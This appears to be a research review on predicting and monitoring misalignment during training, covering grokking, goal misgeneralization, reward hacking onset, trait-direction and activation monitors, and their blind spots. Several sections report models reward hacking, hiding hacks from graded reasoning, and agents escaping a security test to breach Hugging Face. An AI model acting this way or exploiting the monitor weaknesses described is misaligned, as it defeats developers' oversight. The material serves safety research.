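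To test a forecast of which solution a run will reach, researchers need runs that reach different solutions, whereas they can test a forecast of timing on runs that all end the same way. The forecast of the solution also has to be more accurate than a prediction based only on the recipe, meaning everything developers choose before training, such as the data, the architecture and the learning rate. If 90% of the runs from one recipe reach the same solution, always predicting that solution will be right 90% of the time without looking at any weights.

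### Oscillations in the early loss

Networks grok only with some settings, and finding those settings by training every network to the end is slow. In an early attempt to speed this up, *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proposed using a run's first 400 steps to predict whether it will grok. In one of the paper's networks, which learned addition modulo 97, training accuracy was close to perfect within 300 steps, while test accuracy took about 7,000 steps to reach that level.

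Their signal is how strongly the training loss oscillates. Other researchers had noticed that grokking tends to accompany "slingshots", in which training repeatedly switches between stable and unstable behavior. To measure the oscillation, Notsawo and colleagues filter out the slow trend in the loss *L* and add up the squares of what remains:

activity = ∫ *L*(*t*)² d*t*

This equals the total energy of the curve's Fourier transform, up to a constant. The paper is unclear about which frequencies count. Its abstract defines the signal as the strength of the low-frequency components, but its method removes the slowly varying part of the curve.

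Notsawo and colleagues trained networks with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. Their map of the activity over the first 400 steps looks similar to their map of test accuracy at step 10,000. A blog summary of *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* also plots activity against final accuracy for several training set sizes.

The signal is therefore available after 4% of the planned training, but the runs compared used different settings. Learning rate and weight decay affect both the oscillations and the outcome, and an engineer knows them before training starts. Showing that the loss curve adds information would require comparing runs that have the same settings but differ in whether they generalize. Large learning rates can also increase the oscillations without leading to generalization, and this effect may not be visible early in training. Notsawo and colleagues also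 counted every network that generalized as grokking, even if it did so without a long delay.

### Learning a general method and then abandoning it

A network can also reach a general solution and later lose it. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studies this with the regression problem described earlier, in which a transformer sees pairs (*x*, *y*) and must infer the coefficients *t* that connect them. Each *t* came from a fixed list of *M* tasks, and *M* is called the task diversity. The transformer can approximate either of two methods.

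*Ridge regression* estimates *t* from the examples in the input, with a slight pull toward zero:

*t̂* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + σ²*I*)⁻¹ *X*ᵀ*Y*

*X* and *Y* contain the examples, and σ² is the noise variance, which was 0.125. This method works for any task, including those not on the list.

The *discrete minimum mean squared error* predictor, or dMMSE, relies on having memorized the list. It takes a weighted average of the *M* known tasks, giving each one a weight of

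exp(−(sum of squared errors on the examples) / 2σ²)

Suppose there is one coefficient, the list contains only *t* = 1 and *t* = 2, and the input contains a single example with *x* = 1.

| Observed *y* | Ridge estimate of *t* | dMMSE estimate of *t* |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.42 | 1.69 |
| 5 | 4.44 | 2.00 |

In the second row, the true coefficient is probably close to 5. Ridge's estimate gets closer to it with each example, but dMMSE's estimate can never go above 2. On tasks from the list, dMMSE makes the best possible predictions. Its advantage over ridge shrinks as the list grows, and with infinitely many tasks the two methods make the same predictions.

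Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with values of *M* from 1 to 32,768, as well as one with unlimited tasks. With only a few tasks, the model went straight to memorizing them. Larger lists produced a detour, which they call transient ridge:

| Number of tasks *M* | Loss on tasks not on the list | Final method |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | Falls toward ridge's level, then rises | Close to dMMSE |
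| 182 to 256 | Falls, then rises part of the way | Between the two |
| 362 or more | Falls and stays low | Close to ridge |

The useful predictor here is *M*, which developers know before training starts. But the boundaries in the table come from training models with many different values of *M* to the end, and nobody could have calculated them beforehand. An early behavioral test would be misleading, because when its loss is near its lowest, a model trained on 128 tasks appears to have learned the general method, as a model trained on 362 tasks has, but only the 362-task model will keep it.

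They explain the detour with the free energy formula's tradeoff between accuracy and complexity, in which accuracy matters relatively more as training goes on. With few tasks, memorizing is both simpler and more accurate than ridge, so there should be no detour. With an intermediate number, memorizing is still more accurate but has become more complex, so the model should learn ridge first and then switch to memorizing. With many tasks, memorizing is much more complex and barely more accurate, so the switch should come very late.

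To check this, Carroll and colleagues estimated the LLC of the finished models. Among the models that memorized, the LLC rose with *M* and exceeded ridge's at about the point where the detours began. It stopped rising above *M* = 32. They had not expected this, and it may mean that these models only partly implement dMMSE.

This explanation cannot yet be used for forecasting, because predicting when a model will stop using ridge would require the loss and LLC of a memorizing solution it has not reached. The theory also implies that the memorizing solution should always replace ridge eventually, but above the threshold it never did. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the possible reasons include limited capacity, too little training or a loss of the ability to adapt, but they leave the question open.

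### The same recipe, different goals

Changing the training recipe changed the outcome in the regression models, but in reinforcement learning, changing only the random seed can change it. In the original version of the yellow-line maze described earlier, Langosco and colleagues gave trained agents a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agents chose the gem, apparently because they had learned to seek a color rather than a shape.

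The simplified mazes in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* cut training time from 40 GPU-hours to 40 GPU-minutes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek could therefore train 100 agents that differed only in the seed, which set both the starting weights and the training mazes. Given the original choice, most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem. When the alternative was a green line, many preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. Most agents in both groups remained competent.

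The explanation is that the network receives each image as separate red, green and blue channels, and a yellow object appears in both red and green. An agent can learn to find the object through either channel. One that relies on green will go to a green line, which looks like a preference for shape, and one that relies on red will go to the gem.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this with 100 more agents trained on plain black backgrounds. When offered a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, although many had no strong preference. This choice accounted for 56% of the variance in how often they chose the yellow gem over the red line, so the channel explains much of that behavior but not all of it. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so shape may also have mattered to it.

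Rare outcomes are even harder to predict. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A developer who trained a dozen agents would probably never see this goal, and couldn't tell from the training recipe which seed would produce it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek ask whether developers should look for signs of such outliers early in training. Their results come from finished agents, so they don't show how early an agent settles on a channel.

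### Predicting goals from the training history

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict an agent's goals from its training history alone. They trained 298 agents in mazes to reach an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. They then trained many of the agents a second time, with a different object. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object the agent reached first.

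The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used three quarters of an agent's choices to give each object a score, and these scores correctly predicted 89.7% of the remaining choices, excluding near-ties. Shape generally mattered more than color. Black, the color of the walls, mattered least. Agents often kept their first-stage preferences through the second stage.

Their model, called latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with 10 numbers that determine how much the agent values each color and shape. An object's value *v* is the sum of the values of its two features. If it is the only object in the maze, the predicted probability that the agent reaches it is

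*P* = *e*^*v* / (1 + *e*^*v*)

The model simulates training by adjusting the 10 numbers to raise *P* for the training object, with a penalty for being too certain. The adjustment stops when *v* reaches 1/τ, where τ is the strength of the penalty. The fitted τ was 0.698, so *v* stops at 1.43 and *P* at 0.81. The model divides the increase among the object's features according to their salience, which is how readily the network learns to value them.

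The fitted saliences were 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds. If one starts from zero and ignores the smaller interactions between features, the model gives these values:

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 0.81 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.02 | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.02 | 0.41 | 0.63 |

After training on the red cross, the agent already values red, so it has less to learn about diamonds in the second stage. In this example, reversing the two stages changes whether the agent prefers crosses or diamonds of the same color. Brown and Young observed similar order effects in real agents whose two goals shared a feature.

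Across all the agents, the full model identified the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs, again excluding near-ties. The figure was 79.0% when counting only episodes in which the agent reached one of the two objects. Both figures are for the agents used to fit the model, but holding out a quarter of the training histories hardly changed its average error. A version that used only the last stage of training got 77.3% of pairs right, so the earlier stage matters. Ignoring the order of the stages gave 87.1%, so order made little difference on average.

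Predicting what a new agent will do requires only information about it that is available before its training starts, although fitting the saliences requires training and testing other agents first. The main limitation is that Brown and Young trained only one agent per history. The model makes the same prediction for every seed, and we can't tell from their data how often that prediction would be wrong. Their colors also avoid the ambiguity that divided the agents seeking a yellow line, because red, green and blue each appear in a single channel. Brown and Young used one kind of network, one kind of maze and at most two stages.

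### When reward hacking takes over

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) include chance in the prediction. They used reinforcement learning to train language models to solve programming problems, but left a loophole in the grading. In most runs, the model could earn full reward by writing its own test function and passing it. They define the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled solutions hack.

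The timing of the onset also determines which behavior the final model has, because a run that stops before the onset produces a model that mostly doesn't hack.

Deng and colleagues found a case where the model that hacked more often before training reached the onset later. Starting from the same model, they could also shift the onset by changing the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of solutions sampled per problem. Even repeated runs of the same recipe differed.

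SimHack simulates how behavior changes, without simulating the weights:

1. Sample many solutions from the model before training. For each problem, estimate the probabilities that a solution is correct, hacks or does neither.
2. For each simulated step, take the problems that the recipe schedules and draw solutions at random with those probabilities.
3. Update the probabilities for every problem according to which solutions would have earned reward.
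4. Continue to the end of training, and repeat the simulation 100 times to get a distribution of onsets.

In simplified form, the update is

*S*(*t* + 1) ∝ α · *S*(*t*) + β

where *S* is the set of probabilities, α strengthens or weakens existing tendencies and β adds new ones. Both depend on the solutions just drawn, so a successful hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on others. Deng and colleagues learn these effects from complete reference runs.

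In the main test, the simulator was fitted to 10 runs of a 0.6-billion-weight model and used to predict the onset for a 4-billion-weight model under eight recipes. The average error in the median onset was 11.3%, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. Using five real runs of each target recipe to predict five others was less accurate, with an average error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67.

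Both methods had exactly zero error on one of the eight recipes, probably because hacking rarely or never became dominant and the onset was set to the final step. Without that recipe, the simulator is still more accurate, with an average error of 12.9%, compared with 26.9% for the five real runs. The simulator was hardly better than the five real runs at predicting the early end of the range, the step by which a fifth of runs would reach the onset.

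The predictions were good enough to use in choosing how to order the problems. When Deng and colleagues trained on four orderings selected with the simulator, the onset came 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orderings. The 10 reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for one run of the larger model.

SimHack forecasts reward hacking before the target run begins, using samples from the starting model, a detector for the hack, and reference runs in which hacking has already developed on the same problems. It therefore could not give the first warning of an unknown exploit. It uses no internal measurements, so it is a baseline that an internal measure of reward hacking would have to improve on.

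### What early weights add to the recipe

Early weights can predict a run's outcome better than its training recipe does only if runs of the same recipe end differently and the difference is already present at the checkpoint. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, studied a case that meets both conditions. They trained 278 small transformers, differing only in their seed, on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. They then fine-tuned each model to compute angles between lines joining cities. Each fine-tuning example used cities that were either all in the Americas or all outside them, while the test examples mixed the two groups.

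The models' pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, but their accuracy on the combined test ranged from 7% to 50%. In a random sample of 43 models, each fine-tuned 10 times, the pretraining seed explained about 74% of the variance. Most of the difference was therefore already in the weights before fine-tuning began.

The differences between runs were also present before pretraining ended. For 266 of the runs, Yang and Park fine-tuned the first checkpoint at which the loss reached a set value, and the results had a correlation of 0.84 with those from the final checkpoints. The runs reached that loss between 35% and 100% of the way through pretraining, so the checkpoints near the end must account for some of the agreement.

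Predicting the outcome from the weights without fine-tuning was much harder. Summaries of the representation's geometry barely correlated with the outcome. The best measure was a linear probe trained to extract the answer to the angle task from the pretrained model. The 27 models with the highest probe scores included 7 of the 15 best, compared with about 1.5 expected by chance. The 27 with the lowest pretraining loss included 2. The probe still missed 8 of the 15 best models, and it required knowing the fine-tuning task.

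The starting weights did not usefully predict a run's result. Yang and Park combined the starting weights of each of 10 seeds with the training data order of every other seed. A seed's original result had little correlation with the results of its starting weights under other data orders (−0.12) or of its data order with other starting weights (0.02). They ran each combination only once, but this suggests that the outcome depends on how the starting weights and data order interact.

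*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) suggests why a prediction can come too early. During an initial chaotic phase, even extremely small changes to the weights reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge. This effect faded rapidly as training continued. If the final solution depends on events in this phase, no measurement taken before the phase ends can identify it. But runs whose weights diverge can still behave the same on new inputs, so a model's generalization isn't necessarily settled when this phase ends.

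In reinforcement learning, chance can matter for much longer because the model produces its own training data. Suppose a model hacks once in 10,000 solutions on average, and each training step samples 256 solutions. Each step then has about a 2.5% chance of including a hack. If the rate stays constant until the first hack, that hack will appear between about step 4 and step 90 in 80% of runs. Training can reinforce the hack only after the model has sampled it, so reinforcement could start dozens of steps apart in two runs with identical initial weights. Even a perfect measurement of those weights would not reveal the step at which the hack will appear, only its 2.5% chance of appearing at each step.

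## Monitoring language models for misalignment during fine-tuning

A developer can examine each checkpoint even when nobody can predict how the training run will end. Fine-tuning makes this easier in one respect, because the starting model has already learned the concepts of honesty and harm from its training text. Researchers can find the directions in its activations that represent these concepts and measure how far fine-tuning shifts the activations along them.

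### Trait directions

At each layer, a language model represents the text it has read as a list of several thousand numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Many concepts correspond roughly to directions in this space. To find the direction for a trait such as harmlessness, researchers compare the model with itself under opposite instructions:

1. Write some instructions that ask the model to show the trait and others that ask for the opposite.
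2. Give the model the same questions under both kinds of instruction, and record its activations at one layer.
3. Average the activations for each kind, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1:

*d* = (*h*⁺ − *h*⁻) / ‖*h*⁺ − *h*⁻‖

Projecting a checkpoint onto the direction *d* means running a fixed set of neutral prompts through it, averaging the activations to get *h*, and taking the dot product *s* = *h* · *d*. The drift is the change in *s* since fine-tuning began.

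Suppose the activations have only two dimensions. If the average is (3, 1) under harmless instructions and (0, −3) under harmful ones, the difference is (3, 4) and the direction, scaled to length 1, is (0.6, 0.8). A starting model at (4, 3) scores 4.8. A later checkpoint at (3, 2) scores 3.4, a drift of −1.4, toward the state the model is in when told to ignore safety. A checkpoint at (4.8, 2.4) scores 4.8, the same as the starting model, because the projection ignores movement at right angles to the direction.

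Chen, Arditi and colleagues applied this method to monitoring fine-tuning in 2025, using what they called persona vectors. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), their procedure extracts a vector automatically and needs only a plain-language description of the trait. Subtracting a multiple of the vector from the activations while the model generates text suppresses the trait, which is evidence that the direction affects behavior and isn't just correlated with it.

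### Seven traits and four models

In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. They extracted a direction for each trait from each starting model, using 10 instructions and 30 questions per trait, and never updated these directions. At each checkpoint, they used 115 neutral prompts to compute a drift value for each trait.

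To turn these values into an alarm, the researchers needed examples of models becoming misaligned. They fine-tuned four open models of 7 to 9 billion weights (Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2) on four datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, ordinary math problems, and a mostly harmless mixture with some harmful requests. They used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. Every 10 steps, they asked the model 72 open-ended questions, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The misalignment rate is the share of answers that were misaligned, after excluding incoherent answers, refusals and code.

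For each model, they then fitted a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate the misalignment rate from the seven drift values. The alarm goes off when the estimate exceeds 6%. They tested the alarm on 36 runs with three new datasets: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation, and number sequences with sinister associations.

Of the 468 checkpoints in these runs, 217 had a measured misalignment rate above 6%. The monitor missed 4 of them (1.8%) and wrongly flagged 5 of the other 251 (2.0%). Grading the final checkpoints' answers with Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of GPT-4o did not change which of the 36 runs were above 6%.

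### Accurate but not early

The alarm gave almost no advance notice. In the 24 runs that crossed the 6% line, it came at these times:

| Alarm | Runs |
|---|---|
| 20 steps before the crossing | 1 |
| 10 steps before | 3 |
| At the same checkpoint | 16 |
| 10 steps after | 4 |

The mean lead time was 0.4 steps and the median was zero, so this is a concurrent signal. Nghiem and colleagues recommend it for screening checkpoints rather than for advance warning.

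The low error rates and the short lead time reflect the same result. The 4 missed checkpoints come from the 4 late alarms, and the 5 wrongly flagged checkpoints are those where an early alarm had already gone off. Scoring each checkpoint separately penalizes early warning. If the alarm had come 20 steps early in all 24 runs, 48 of the 251 safe checkpoints (19%) would have counted as errors.

The monitor's design also explains the timing, because Nghiem and colleagues fitted it to the misalignment rate at the current checkpoint. Even a perfect version would give no advance warning. To do that, a monitor would have to predict the rate at a later checkpoint from current activations. This can work in grokking because a memorizing circuit hides the generalizing one for a time. Fine-tuning on harmful advice may hide nothing in this way, in which case the model's answers would change as soon as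 its internal state does.

The crossing itself is also imprecise. With 72 answers, a single answer moves the rate by 1.4 percentage points, and a model whose true rate is 6% would often measure 3% or 9%. A difference of one checkpoint between alarm and crossing could easily be chance. (Researchers also disagree about whether this kind of misalignment arrives suddenly or gradually, as a later section describes.)

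The monitor raised no false alarms in the 12 runs that stayed below 6%, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as 22%. These runs were also an easy test, because they all used the number sequences, which barely changed these models.

The monitor requires less computation per checkpoint than the behavioral test. The model only has to process 115 prompts, whereas the behavioral test requires it to write 72 answers, with two GPT-4o calls for each. A developer could run the monitor often and the full test only after an alarm. But calibrating the monitor took 12 fine-tuning runs per model, with a full behavioral test at every checkpoint, so it saves computation overall only after many more runs of the same kind.

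### What the seven traits add

Nghiem and colleagues compared their monitor with others that they fitted to the same runs:

| Quantity measured | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Persona vector for "evil" | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Seven main directions of activation change | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Main axis of drift in the seven traits | 18.9% | 4.8% |
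| Total size of activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The persona vector is a single direction, found with Chen and colleagues' method of comparing activations from evil and helpful answers. It flagged nearly all the dangerous checkpoints, but also a quarter of the safe ones. The choice of traits matters, since monitoring seven unrelated traits, such as humor and formality, missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, and monitoring seven random directions missed 43.9%. The next section covers a similar single signal, the toxic persona feature.

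The seven traits may not all be necessary. Monitoring honesty alone missed only 2.8% of the 217 dangerous checkpoints, and monitoring honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility gave the same results as monitoring all seven. A different set of three, which had looked the most robust on the calibration data, missed 63 dangerous checkpoints, including every one from Llama. A developer choosing traits before seeing the test results could have picked either set of three.

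The results also depended on the statistical method. With the same seven traits, a linear model missed 16.6% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 21.1% of safe ones. Gradient boosting, which also uses decision trees, missed 2.3% but flagged 11.6%. Calibration data gave little reason to prefer the random forest to gradient boosting, so the 2.0% figure is probably somewhat optimistic.

The result also depends on calibrating the monitor on similar harm. The test set's financial advice and misinformation are both forms of bad advice, much like the medical data used for calibration. When Nghiem and colleagues left the medical advice out of calibration and tested on it, the monitor missed 85% of the dangerous checkpoints for Llama and all of them for Qwen and Gemma. With a different calibration set, which had no bad advice but included stories that encouraged reckless sports, the monitor missed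 7.6% of the dangerous checkpoints from advice datasets. Without the sports stories, it missed 68%. So the calibration data doesn't have to include the exact harm, but it usually has to include enough examples of the model becoming misaligned in some way.

### Benign drift and faster training

Harmless fine-tuning also moves a model along these directions. As a control, Nghiem and colleagues had GPT-4o write a careful, safety-conscious story for each prompt used for the reckless sports stories. Models trained on the reckless stories had average misalignment rates of 7.4% to 26.4%, depending on the model, while those trained on the careful stories stayed below 0.5%. Yet the careful stories produced 72% as much drift as the reckless ones in Llama, and 65% as much in Qwen.

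The pattern across the seven traits still distinguished the careful runs from the dangerous ones. At the end of training, the monitor flagged none of the 12 careful runs. Over all checkpoints, it missed 6 of 96 dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2 of 216 safe ones. The careful runs are a better test for false alarms than the number-sequence runs, because the models drifted substantially without becoming misaligned.

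Longer training produced more false alarms. Over 626 steps on ordinary instructions, drift along the main axis accumulated, and an alarm based on that axis alone flagged about 69% of the checkpoints even though the models remained well behaved. Adding the step number and a long harmless run to the calibration reduced this to between 0 and 2.8%, depending on the model, and the alarm still flagged every dangerous checkpoint in long runs on financial advice. But applying the same fix to all seven traits with a linear classifier gave Llama a false-alarm rate of 95%.

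There may be little time to give a warning during full fine-tuning, which changes all of a model's weights. Drift built up over about 60 steps with LoRA, but with full fine-tuning it reached its plateau by step 10, the first checkpoint after training began. A monitor that runs every 10 steps would therefore miss the rise. Monitors calibrated on LoRA runs also missed about 22% of the dangerous checkpoints because their estimates were consistently too low. Lowering the threshold would have cut this to 8.9%, but finding the right threshold required the test results.

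The monitor sometimes failed more badly on larger models and from different starting points. A random forest calibrated on the four smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, though it caught all of them in Phi-4, a model of the same size. When fine-tuning started from a model that was already misaligned, the monitor never raised an alarm. It only measures change since the start of the run, so developers have to establish by other means that the starting model is safe.

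### Reward hacking in activations

Nghiem and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. Reward hacking is more often a problem in reinforcement learning, but researchers can study its internal signs by training a model to imitate it. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned two versions each of Llama, Qwen and Falcon models, one on ordinary instructions and the other on answers that exploit weaknesses in how a grader awards points.

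The monitor passes each token's activations through a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts them into features, only a few of which are active at a time. A linear classifier then estimates the probability that the activations came from the hacking model. The monitor averages this probability over the tokens and layers and flags the answer if the average is at least 0.5.

They tested the monitor on models it had not seen, trained on mixtures with 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking examples. The average probability generally rose with the share of hacking data. Measured against GPT-4o's judgment of the answers, the monitor's F1 scores on these models ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. F1 combines the share of hacks caught with the share of flagged answers that are hacks, and it depends heavily on how common hacks are. If 80% of answers were hacks, a monitor that flagged every answer would score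 0.89.

The training labels also complicate the result, because they record which model produced the activations, not whether a particular answer was a hack. The classifier could therefore be partly recognizing the effects of a fine-tuning dataset, much as Howe's label-free probe detected interventions. The agreement with GPT-4o suggests that Wilhelm and colleagues found more than these effects, but it does not rule out that the classifier partly relies on them.

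The signal often appeared early in an answer. In Llama it was strongest near the start of the written reasoning, while in Qwen it grew toward the end. A monitor of this kind could interrupt an answer before the user sees it. But it could give early warning during training only if the probability rose at checkpoints before the model started hacking, and comparing models trained on different mixtures doesn't test that.

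### Defining when reward hacking begins

To measure lead time, researchers have to say when hacking starts, and this is difficult when the reward comes from another language model's opinion. Rubric-based reinforcement learning works this way, with a judge model scoring answers against written criteria. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made the problem tractable by giving the judge a known weakness:

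training reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 if the answer has a certain feature

The feature could be particular words, a blessing, praise of the answer itself or a rigid format. Each run trained a 4-billion-parameter model on one task, either instruction following or health questions, with one feature. Hacking developed in six of the eight combinations of task and feature.

They define onset as the earliest step at which two smoothed quantities both exceed their thresholds. One is the average gap between the training reward and the ordinary score. The other is the share of high-scoring answers that have the feature. They repeat this for 12 pairs of thresholds and take the most common onset step, with the earliest and latest as the range.

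| Task | Feature | Onset | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| Instructions | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Health | Particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Health | Blessing | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |

The ranges show how much a lead time can depend on the definition of onset. In the format run, an alarm at step 350 would be 49 steps late by the most lenient thresholds and 93 steps early by the strictest. SimHack's definition, which requires at least half of the sampled solutions to hack, could give a different lead time. The gap also doesn't measure quality, because it is half the share of answers with the feature. Wang and colleagues describe reward hacking as exploiting the judge while true quality stagnates or falls,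 but a run can meet their test for onset while the ordinary score is still rising.

The odds ratio in the last column compares how common the feature is in good and poor answers. Wang and colleagues computed it from the first 60 steps, before hacking began in any run. Features that tended to accompany good answers led to hacking sooner, probably because training reinforced them along with the good answers. Behavior alone therefore gives some indication of when hacking will begin, but only to someone who already knows which feature the judge favors.

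Their own detector doesn't need that knowledge. It is a language-model agent that reads the training log, compares early answers with late ones and searches for the step at which a suspicious pattern took hold. The best version's errors totaled 120 steps over the six runs. Two monitors that examined each step in isolation detected no hacking in three of the runs. But the agent needs the late answers for its comparison, so it dates the onset in retrospect. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison gives no false-alarm rate.

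### When training acts on the signal

All the monitors described so far only observe. If training also rewards a model for keeping the signal low, the signal may fall without the behavior improving. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning.

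Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the grader could see the model's reasoning. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate.

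Suppose the number of hacks rose by the same 26%. The model would have mentioned 888 of every 1,000 hacks at the start, and about 801 of 1,260 at the end. Someone counting only the admitted hacks would think hacking had fallen by about 10%, when it had actually risen by 26%.

This evidence is about text and doesn't carry over directly to activations. A model can carry out a hack without mentioning it in its written reasoning, but not without computing it somewhere, so an activation monitor might have kept working in Google's run. It might not work if training penalized the activation signal itself, because training can calculate how every weight affects a projection and adjust the weights to lower the penalty. In the two-dimensional example, training could restore the harmlessness score to 4.8 by moving the model to (4.8, 2.4) instead of back to its starting point.

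The error rates that Nghiem and colleagues measured therefore apply only while the monitor's output doesn't influence training. Even without a penalty for triggering the monitor, a developer who keeps changing the training recipe until the monitor raises no alarm selects both for safe runs and for misaligned runs that the monitor misses.

### What developers run today

Some developers already monitor models' written reasoning. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's report on a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped from a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI states that its deployed reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but the monitor was not running during the test. Henry also searched OpenAI's report and an outside investigation by the evaluation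 group METR, and found no mention of activations in either.

Developers have a growing reason to look inside their models. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported a decline in how well monitors can follow GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain networks completely to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Some of Anthropic's production monitors are now based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems (Nanda, Engels and colleagues,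 *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, December 2025).

There is little independent evidence on how well such monitors work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers poorly understand their effectiveness and limits. Production monitoring also looks for current misbehavior, whereas the alarms in this report are meant to warn of a change in generalization before it happens. Lindsey lists catching misaligned behavior as it happens and anticipating how training will shape a model's alignment as separate needs.

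## Whether finer behavioral tests give the same warning

Almost any internal signal will look early if the behavioral test it is compared with is coarse enough. Suppose a model's answers and its activations both begin to change at step 100, but the developers' test doesn't detect the change until step 500. The activations appear to give 400 steps of warning, but a more sensitive behavioral test would give the same warning. If coarse tests account for most of the published lead times, developers should improve their tests, which require no access to the weights and no theory of what happens inside the network.

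### How scoring can turn a gradual change into a jump

This argument became well known in a debate about emergent abilities, which small language models seem to lack and larger ones seem to acquire suddenly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, traced much of the suddenness to the way researchers score answers. Many tests give credit only if every token of the answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, an answer of *L* tokens is entirely right with probability *p*^*L*. For 20 tokens, this gives:

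| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1.2% |
| 85% | 3 | 3.9% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 98% | 0.4 | 67% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while the share of exact matches stays low and then rises sharply. A small test makes this rise look more sudden. For example, a model in the first row has a 56% chance of scoring zero on a test of 50 questions.

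Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the hand-labeled emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting wrong digits, the sudden improvement became gradual. When they kept the original metric but asked many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also produced new "emergent" abilities in image networks by choosing a harsh metric.

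They compared models of different sizes, but the arithmetic is the same for successive checkpoints of one model. An internal measure that rises while the exact-match rate is still near 1% may be tracking per-token accuracy, which anyone could calculate from the outputs.

The original progress measures for grokking, restricted and excluded loss, are hard to classify as internal or behavioral. Both depend only on the logits, which are the network's outputs, so anyone who already knew the key frequencies could calculate them without seeing the weights.

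### Measuring very low success rates

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, made behavioral tests much more sensitive with a method called PassUntil. It puts the same question to a model again and again until *r* answers have passed, and estimates the success rate from the number of attempts *K*:

success rate = *r* / *K*

They set *r* to 1 or 2 and stopped after about 100,000 attempts. One success in 40,000 attempts gives an estimate of 0.0025%, which an ordinary test would record as zero. Small models that had seemed unable to do a task succeeded about once in 100,000 attempts, and success rates rose steadily with model size.

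The rise often followed a simple law, in which *N* is the number of weights and *c* and α are constants fitted to the data:

success rate = exp(−*c* · *N*^−α)

Hu and colleagues used models with up to 1.5 billion weights to predict that a model with 2.4 billion would pass 5.987% of the time on a set of programming problems. The actual figure was 5.990%. In a second series of models, the same method predicted 4.40% and the actual figure was 4.28%. Both predictions are good, but the second error is larger, so the first match was probably lucky.

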